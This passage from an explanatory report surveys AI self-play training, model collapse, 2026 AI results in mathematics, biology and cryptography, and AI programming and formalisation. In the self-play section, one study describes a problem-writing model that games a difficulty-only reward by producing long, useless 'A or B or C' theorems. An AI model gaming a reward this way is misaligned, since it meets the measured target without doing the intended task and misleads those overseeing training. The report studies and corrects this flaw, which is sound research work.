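The prediction holds fairly well for Phi-4-mini. For Llama on competition problems, early and late use differ by 2.2 points, about two thirds of the average benefit of the outside answers, so timing seems to matter more than the theory predicts. The quality of the outside source matters too. DeepSeek-V3 got 60 percent of the competition problems right, well above either small model, but only 91 percent of the school problems, barely more than Llama had reached by itself.

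Yu and colleagues found the same levelling off. Self-training raised the average mathematics score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores.

These are mostly efficiency gains. Training a model on those of its own answers that it rates highest makes it more likely to give answers it could already give. Power sampling has a similar effect without any training.

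### Models that write their own problems

A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as a model improves, since the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. In self-play, a language model writes problems as well as solving them. Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, do this without human-written problems. In Absolute Zero, a single model writes and solves programming tasks, and running the code determines which answers are correct. R-Zero trains two copies of a model, one to write problems and one to solve them. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so when most attempts make the same error, it counts the wrong answer as correct.

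The problem-writer needs a reward of its own. A typical formula, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, is

$$r=1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|$$

The writer earns a reward of 1 for a problem the solver gets right half the time, 0.5 for one it gets right a quarter of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves. As the solver improves, the writer has to produce harder problems to earn the same reward.

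According to Chen and colleagues, such systems work very well where a program can check the answers. But the gains tend to level off in longer runs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trace this to problem-writers that learn to produce difficult but useless problems. They ran self-play on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each theorem the model hadn't proved, the problem-writer produced an easier, related one for practice. When the problem-writer's reward depended only on difficulty, over 80 percent of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10 percent of the originals. The conclusions also grew to almost ten times the normal length. Lean checked every proof correctly, but the practice no longer helped much with the original theorems.

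To fix this, they had a third copy of the model score each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. With this guide, the fitted curve levels off at 67.1 percent of the theorems, compared with 65.5 percent without it. That difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fits, though the guided version was ahead throughout the run. The guided model's limit was also 7 percent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the theorems alone. The guided model proved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. A second or longer ordinary run might also have proved some of these, since the guided run generated twice as many proofs.

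After about 200 rounds of self-play, this 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four attempts at each. But the small model had tried each theorem about 1,600 times, eight per round. A fairer comparison is with the original small model given a similar number of attempts, and the self-play model proved more theorems than that one too. The practice problems therefore helped the model prove some theorems that it did not prove through repeated attempts alone, which is a capability gain at that number of attempts.

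The process still involved some human judgement. Bailey and colleagues read practice theorems during a long trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

### Running out of ideas

A problem-writer can also repeat itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had a model write small interactive worlds as Python programs, including games and simulated office tools, and then learn to act in them. To find worlds worth practising in, the model also wrote a hint for each. The writer earned part of its reward from the difference that the hint made:

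$$r_D=\text{average score with the hint}-\text{average score without it}$$

In one puzzle, the score rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it, so the puzzle was hard but solvable. The hint would not change the score on an impossible or easy puzzle. The rest of the reward was higher for worlds in which the model succeeded about half the time.

The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged these scores on eight tests that it hadn't trained on:

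| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Trained on 400 environments written by people | 53.0 |
| Full self-play | 58.3 |
| Self-play without human documents | 53.5 |
| Self-play without a memory of earlier worlds | 53.2 |
| Self-play with no memory and no training for the writer | 40.5 |

In full self-play, each world started from a passage from one of 15,000 human-written documents on mathematics and science. Without these passages, the model that wrote the worlds at one point produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The version without documents and the version without memory both peaked after about 110 of the 400 training steps and then got worse, while the full version was still strong near the end. So the strongest version depended on human text for variety, even though no human wrote the tasks.

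About four fifths of the total gain came from four sets of logic and pattern puzzles that resemble the practice worlds. Scores on the two AIME mathematics competitions rose by only about one point each. These gains look more like the result of broad practice at puzzles than a general rise in ability, although scores on science questions and programming also rose by 4 to 5 points.

### When nobody can check the real problem

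A practice problem can have a reliable answer key even when the real problem doesn't. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, used such practice problems to train a model on one difficult programming problem at a time. The model first writes a program and then describes the problem that the program solves, so running the program gives the right outputs by construction. A second copy of the model practises on a series of these problems and then attempts the real one.

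In one real problem, the solver gets a list of numbers and must find the largest divisor each number can share with others in a group of a given size. For pairs from the list 6, 9, 12 and 20, the answer for 20 is 4, which it shares with 12. The practice problems began with finding the largest number that divides enough of the list and built up to finding the largest shared divisor for each number.

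Self-play raised the model's average success rate by 35 percentage points without any check on the real problems, and most of the gain came within the first ten training steps. But on problems that the original model solved in fewer than a tenth of its attempts, the gain was close to zero. The method therefore makes a model reliable at what it can already sometimes do, which is useful when nobody can recognise the right answer among many attempts. Majority voting worked slightly better than self-play when the right answer was already the most common, but much worse when it was the second most common, so self-play was doing more than amplifying the most popular answer.

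### Starting from nothing

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went furthest in removing human data. They started with two small, randomly initialized networks. One wrote short programs in a language much like Brainfuck, and the other learned to predict the programs' output.

The writer received a higher reward when learning from a program's output would continue the other network's recent progress. Rewarding it for output that was hard to predict would have encouraged it to produce random noise. Within 512 rounds, the writer had written a program that generates the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Picking programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds.

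Cowsik and colleagues then tested the predictor on real text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. Its loss fell steadily as they increased the computation, and much faster than with random programs. The predictor could also work out simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples. But data generated from artificial grammars worked better for text and code.

The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, far fewer than a useful language model, and the researchers used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings. A model can learn repetition, nesting and counting from a program, and these help it predict almost anything, but it can't learn facts such as the capital of France that way. Cowsik and colleagues therefore see the method as a possible addition to natural data, not a replacement.

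### Model collapse

Training on unfiltered output can erase rare topics even if the model copies its data perfectly. Suppose 1,000 documents include 100 that each cover a different rare topic. A model learns the exact share of every topic and writes 1,000 new documents, and its successor trains only on those. Each rare topic has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the new documents, and later models trained the same way can't recover a missing topic.

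| Rounds of training on model output | Rare topics left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

Shumailov and others (2024) showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of their data and eventually degenerate, a process called model collapse.

Training on its own output also makes a model less accurate. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 100 measurements with a spread of 10 centimetres, so its typical error is 1 centimetre. It then generates 100 new heights around its estimate, and the next model learns only from those. Each round adds another random error. If the spread stays the same, the typical error after t rounds is √t centimetres, or 10 centimetres after 100 rounds.

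The outcome changes if each model trains on everything so far, including the original measurements. The newest batch is then only a fraction 1/t of the data, so its error counts for less and less, and the typical error is

$$\sqrt{1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}}<1.3\text{ centimetres}$$

however many rounds there are. The rare topics also stay in the collection. Gerstgrasser and others (2024) proposed this remedy, accumulating real and synthetic data together, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Companies that keep their older data can do the same, so the spread of model-written text on the web doesn't doom future models.

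Filtering can remove errors from a model's output, which keeping the old data would not do. For example, a filter can check every sum with a calculator and discard the wrong ones. But filtering can't restore a topic that the model has stopped writing about, and a filter that prefers typical answers would speed up the loss of variety.

### Why a perfect judge is not enough

In the cases where self-play added an ability, something outside the model determined the result, so the model couldn't simply assert it. Examples are the rules of Go, the Lean proof checker and a Python interpreter. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern across the papers they surveyed. Self-improvement is strongest with proof checkers, followed by software tests, then models as judges, and is weakest when a model relies on its own confidence. They describe this ranking as an impression from the literature, not a measured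 law.

The evidence so far suggests that lasting gains require a reliable check, but a check doesn't guarantee them. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Lin in which models trained on programming tasks with a correct automatic check first improved and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero. In the Lean experiments, one common training method made the solver's answers so uniform that it almost always or almost never solved a given problem. The problem-writer then earned no reward, and with that method self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. To add abilities, a training loop therefore also needs varied problems at the right level, which a model gets automatically when it plays a game against itself.

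Yu and colleagues found in their survey that most research on self-play is in mathematics, programming and other fields where programs can check the answers. It's much less clear what could check a business plan or a historical argument. An occasional check may be enough in some cases. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, without retraining, and made fewer substantive changes each time. A single outside check in the third round led them to make substantive changes again. Nobody has established how much outside evidence a training loop needs to keep improving.

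## Have models reached mathematical and scientific results that no person had?

In 2026, AI models settled several mathematical questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, and one model, guided by a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs that experts have examined build heavily on existing human mathematics, and it's too early to know how much in them is new. There is less evidence from biology and code-breaking that models have done something people couldn't.

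A result is better evidence of superhuman ability if experts had tried and failed to reach it, and if the answer wasn't in the training data. It also matters how much guidance people gave the model and how much searching it did, though companies often disclose little about either.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers look randomly scattered, but there is a good estimate of how many there are up to any number x:

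$$\pi(x)\approx\int_2^x\frac{dt}{\log t}$$

For x = 1 million, the formula gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of such errors depends on where the zeta function equals zero. For large enough s, this function is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\dots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line. If so, the error in the estimate never grows much faster than the square root of x. Mathematicians failed to prove this for 167 years, though many of their other theorems assume it.

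### The August attempt

In late July 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second session in August, Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. When he urged Claude to have more faith in its abilities, it answered, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder," according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*.

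Claude improved a result related to the hypothesis but didn't prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. Even showing that 100 percent lie on the line would not have proved the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would still make up 0 percent of the total. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* was therefore right that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

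This smaller result is unusually well documented. Experts had spent decades raising the percentage. Claude made the mathematical choices, combining a 2000 paper by Bombieri with recent work by Aryan and others, who had made an older method work without assuming the hypothesis. Both were already published, but nobody seems to have combined them before. The subagents downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had.

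The search was also fairly small. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens in total, which a person could read in a little over six months at eight hours a day.

Youness Lamzouri, an expert at the University of Lorraine, gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours because it was too complicated. He instead read the earlier papers it drew on and found a much simpler proof of the same percentage, along with some further results. A human expert could therefore quickly prove the result from the same sources, but Lamzouri already knew that it could be proved. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, thought Claude's proof contained new ideas.

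### The November proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe narrower groups of primes, such as those ending in 7.

Alpöge published only about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, not an ordinary paper. He wrote that an English version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. Three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

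According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. The original length is therefore a poor measure of how hard the proof is.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the Lean language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct a day after its release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. Because a checker can't confirm that the code states the intended theorem, the communities certified the statement as well as the proof.

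The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The short version passed six checkers.

### Who did what

Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument that Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's argument counts points by finding a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if it is zero ten times over at each point, the way (x − 3)¹⁰ is at x = 3, there can be at most 100 points. The limit is useful because the zeros repeat, but repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers.

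Alpöge saw how two ideas worked together in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to a comparable setting for the real one. This led them to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain could act as one repeated zero. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts to deal with the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

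From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He says he has little mastery of some of the theory, and that his descriptions of those parts paraphrase Claude's summaries. The work took about six weeks from 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Alpöge recognised one of the arguments in them as Stepanov's without the repeated zeros, so part of the inspiration for the proof came from another company's model.

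Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Expert guidance may not have been all that was missing in August, because Alpöge may also have had a better model and certainly had OpenAI's October results.

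### A rival proof by hand

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis became public. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. His manuscript is 940 pages long, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, called the manuscript credible and without major gaps, but that Masullo himself considers it unfit for submission.

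If the manuscript is correct, a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and perhaps was about to. Claude and Alpöge would then have done in six weeks what took Masullo about a hundred times as long. That comparison overstates human performance, though, because it leaves out the mathematicians who spent years on the problem without making progress.

### Other open problems

The argument that Alpöge recognised came from the same release as OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it allows zeros off the line, but it keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that OpenAI's better version puts the boundary at a real part of 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, that allows an error of about 10²¹ in estimating the number of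 primes up to 10²⁴, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis. The November proof has since made the weaker result redundant.

Roberts reports in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, said a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for the proof. The proof drew on techniques that Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed. Some other papers in the same release later needed correction or withdrawal.

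The first fairly famous problem that a language model solved was the planar unit distance problem, in May 2026. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, for example, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have many more, meaning that the number of pairs would grow more slowly than n to any fixed power above 1. OpenAI's model found a counterexample. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that the solution used some highly non-trivial human mathematics but that no human deserved credit for it.

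The September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, took far more search. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on it, and Live Science reported that mathematicians were still struggling to understand it almost a month later. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and they released a stronger result on the day of the Riemann announcement, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Their wider programme grew out of several years of work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa on how an outside force can make a fluid's motion blow up.

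In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps the line through its poles in place. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the answer, a counterexample in a five-page paper that computer checkers have confirmed. The paper is so short that length alone can't explain why experts missed the counterexample for decades.

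### Faster algorithms

Models have also overturned beliefs about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the running-time exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992, and the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

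These exponents matter only in theory. For a list of a billion numbers, the change from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if each step takes no longer. The saving would reach half only with a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. But many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the old assumptions, which any improvement in the exponent refutes.

The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has much wider practical use. The fast method that engineers rely on takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer. In November OpenAI proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can do better. Andreas Maier (2026) discusses the result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. For a million measurements, log n is about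 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new formula gives between a fifth and a quarter as many steps as the old one. The new formula ignores constant factors, which could easily cancel the gain at that size.

### New ideas or new combinations?

The proofs don't show whether models can form new concepts, which the abstraction barrier hypothesis puts in doubt. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told the Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had toyed with but never managed to put together. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

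The Algorithmic Bridge, another newsletter, argues that Claude used existing mathematics in ways no human could but doesn't seem to have invented any new kind. It contrasts this with Terence Tao's March 2026 remark that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics. But Tao's full sentence, which Understanding AI quotes, also allowed for a connection between two areas that nobody had linked before, so a proof made entirely of known parts could meet his standard.

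The expert readings since then describe something close to it. The Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, from Root.cz, summarises an outline by Rubinstein that connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, both long-established subjects. The argument constructs objects that have to be highly divisible but can't be very large. In a much simplified example, any positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is at least 1,048,576, so if the number also has to be below a million, at least one assumption must be false.

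Siniša Slijepčević and colleagues at the University of Zagreb used several dozen AI agents over four days to translate the whole proof into ordinary mathematical language. Slijepčević says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that the accounts published within a day of the announcement covered only the top 15 to 20 percent of the proof. The most valuable ideas seem to lie deeper, in the construction of a "theta tower". Some of the key steps there use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names don't appear in the code. The tower may still be a new idea, even though it builds on human work.

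Slijepčević estimates that a professional mathematician could now check the whole proof by hand, but would probably need several years. Nobody has a short version yet. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a brief derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. Rubinstein's 265-page guide depends on 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

Some mathematicians think a proof nobody understands misses the point. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about why things are true, which this proof doesn't explain at all. Eugenia Cheng compares it to flying to the top of Everest in a helicopter, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

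The Everest comparison illustrates what mathematicians value, but it is less useful for measuring ability, because climbers have reached the summit on foot, while nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### An enzyme and some old ciphers

The best-known and most disputed case outside mathematics is Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours in total. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

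Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

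Even if Anthropic is right on every point, the Copenhagen team had apparently already found much the same thing. The case is then evidence that agents can quickly match expert biologists, but not that they can find something experts can't.

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The models are less likely to have copied these solutions, since nobody had published them. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September.

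Earlier attempts to decipher these texts had failed, but far fewer people had tried than have worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Patient searching also works well in code-breaking, because a wrong key usually produces gibberish while the right one produces readable sentences. Human code-breakers could probably have solved many of these texts with enough time.

### Is it only cheap search?

The other results in this section might have the same explanation, which is that models try more ideas than mathematicians do but are no better at coming up with them.

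Quantity alone can't explain the long proofs, however. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row, and the searcher finds out only at the end whether it worked. The number of attempts it needs depends enormously on how good each guess is:

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 50% | about 10³⁰ |
| 90% | about 38,000 |
| 99% | about 3 |

No amount of computation makes up for guesses as poor as those in the first two rows. Real searches are easier because a model can test parts of a proof as it goes, but large-scale search still works only if the model already has good judgement about what to try next. The August run is consistent with this. It found a result that experts had not found, and a person could read the whole record of its search within half a year.

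Search probably matters more in the choice of problems. A company can set its models to work on thousands of open questions and publish the ones they solve. OpenAI released hundreds of results in a single day without making clear how many problems it had tried. If the failure rate was high, a model's chance of solving a given open problem is much lower than readers of the headlines would think, though the successes are still real. The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest exception, because people had named it as a target long before.

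Whether people would have reached these results with the same effort depends on how effort is counted. They probably would have for the ciphers and the enzyme, so it is fair to call those results an efficiency gain. For the Riemann hypothesis, the equivalent human effort would be six weeks of one mathematician's time, and 167 years of attempts suggest that this would have achieved nothing. Mathematicians might have found a proof eventually. In October, Tao guessed that one might come around 2050 from a partnership of people and AI, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

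## Have models surpassed the programmers and researchers who build them?

Models now beat the best human programmers at many tasks that a computer can score. In 2026, teams of AI agents also took only weeks to finish software projects that would have taken people many years. There is no good evidence yet that models are better than experienced researchers at deciding what to work on, and the most direct test suggests they are worse.

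### Programming contests

Programming contest problems have exact rules and hidden tests, so it is clear whether a program solves them. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, the best team solved 11 of the 12 problems in five hours. OpenAI's models solved all 12 in the same time, and a Google model solved 10, including one that no university team had solved. Neither company published what the computation cost.

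Some contests set problems with no known best answer, such as planning routes for many robots at once, and rank programs by how well they do. In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second in a ten-hour final of this kind, run by the Japanese site AtCoder. Przemysław Dębiak, a programmer who used to work at OpenAI, won by about 9.5 percent. Five months later, an agent from the company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder contest against about 800 people, using roughly $1,300 of computing.

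Contestants at this level are better at contest problems than almost anyone whose code the models learned from, so models have probably surpassed even the best of those programmers at these problems. But time limits favour models, which can write and test hundreds of programs in the time a person takes to write one. Contests don't show what the same person could do with a month.

### Searching for better programs

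Program search has no time limit, and its results are compared with the best code anyone has written so far. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a working program and a second program that scores it. Language models suggest changes, the second program runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into a pool that supplies examples for the next round. The system did worse when its developers removed the pool or used only a small language model, so both the search and the quality of the suggestions mattered.

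Its best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 in 1969, and using this trick twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Each entry can itself be a matrix, so the saving builds up as the matrices grow:

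$$n^{\log_4 49}\approx n^{2.807}\quad\text{becomes}\quad n^{\log_4 48}\approx n^{2.792}$$

Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method also takes 48 multiplications, but it relies on a × b equalling b × a. That is false for matrices, so his method can't be repeated on larger matrices in this way.

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini family of models, surpassed its own builders in a narrow sense by speeding up code that Google's engineers had written to train Gemini. It made one important routine 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve also matched the best known answer about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time.

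A 2026 successor, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* by Yuksekgonul and others, keeps training the model as it searches, using its results on the one problem it is trying to solve. With an open model from OpenAI, the method set records on two mathematical problems and wrote code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, the main requirement is a score that measures what people want, which is easy to define for speed but much harder for most software.

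### Two very large proofs

Contest programs are short, and program search usually improves one small piece of code. The largest things models have built are formalisations, translations of published proofs into a language such as Lean. Human proofs leave out obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier work, but a Lean proof must include every step.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise it since 2024 and holds a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished formalising it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematical library.

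In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, AI agents could do the mathematics but needed software designed by people to organise it. The paper puts their total output at about six billion tokens, which would take a person about a century to read at eight hours a day. The only mathematical guidance they received was an occasional instruction about priorities. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by a group at Columbia University. It maps which theorems depend on which, so that an agent can see what to prove next.

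In October, the company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, which shows that the list of finite simple groups is complete. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from the simple ones, much as whole numbers are built from primes. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, which run to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

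The agents also found mistakes. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy. The worst was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, an essential claim in Walter's 1986 proof is false. The counterexample is the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. To close the gap, the project worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that builds on a theory Solomon published in 1976.

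### Is formalisation a new ability?

Almost every idea in these two projects came from published papers. Buzzard told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, only about what formalisation can now do. Anthropic agrees that the checking is the new part. People can also formalise proofs, so the obvious conclusion is that the agents were just faster.

The size of the difference makes that conclusion less convincing. Georges Gonthier and colleagues took six years, finishing in 2012, to formalise by hand the 255-page proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is one part of the classification. At that pace, 15,000 pages would take one such team about 350 years. Better tools and more teams would shorten this a lot, but no one was going to fund the work. If capability is measured by what can be done on an affordable budget, the full formalisation is a capability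 gain, even though a trained person could do each step.

The 1986 error is harder to classify. Specialists had relied on the theorem for 40 years without reporting the false claim, but few people would have had a reason to check such a proof line by line. Finding the error probably took patience more than insight. Closing the gap in the proof took more than patience, so the company worked with two of the people who know the subject best.

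Formalisation also helps check what other models produce. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

### More code, but not many more releases

Two large studies from 2026 found that companies using models write much more code but release only a little more software. If models were better than programmers at every part of the job, these companies should be producing far more software.

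*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews) doubled per developer, and AI came to write about 90 percent of them. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

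The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Automatic review replaced some human review. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly.

That last figure suggests that quality held up, but it counts only mistakes that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. With less human review, people may notice fewer of them. An order to double output also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without producing anything more.

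Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. They measured coding activity by commits, the small saved changes that make up a project.

| Tools in use | Rise in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% |
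| All of these and autonomous agents | 180% |

The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that with all three kinds of tool, developers made 180 percent more commits but started only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly AI work substitutes for human work in the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a standard economic formula, that value gives

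$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here Y is finished output, A is the work that AI speeds up, and H is the work that people still do, such as deciding what to build, testing it with users and taking responsibility for releasing it. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A rises from 1 to 2.8, an increase of 180 percent, and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. Even if A became infinite, output would rise by only 26 percent.

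Neither study compares a model with a programmer. One would expect a small rise in releases if models were mediocre programmers, but also if they were superhuman programmers working for people who couldn't keep up. This makes the studies weak evidence about how well models write code, though they are good evidence that writing code was only part of the job.

### Agents that do AI research

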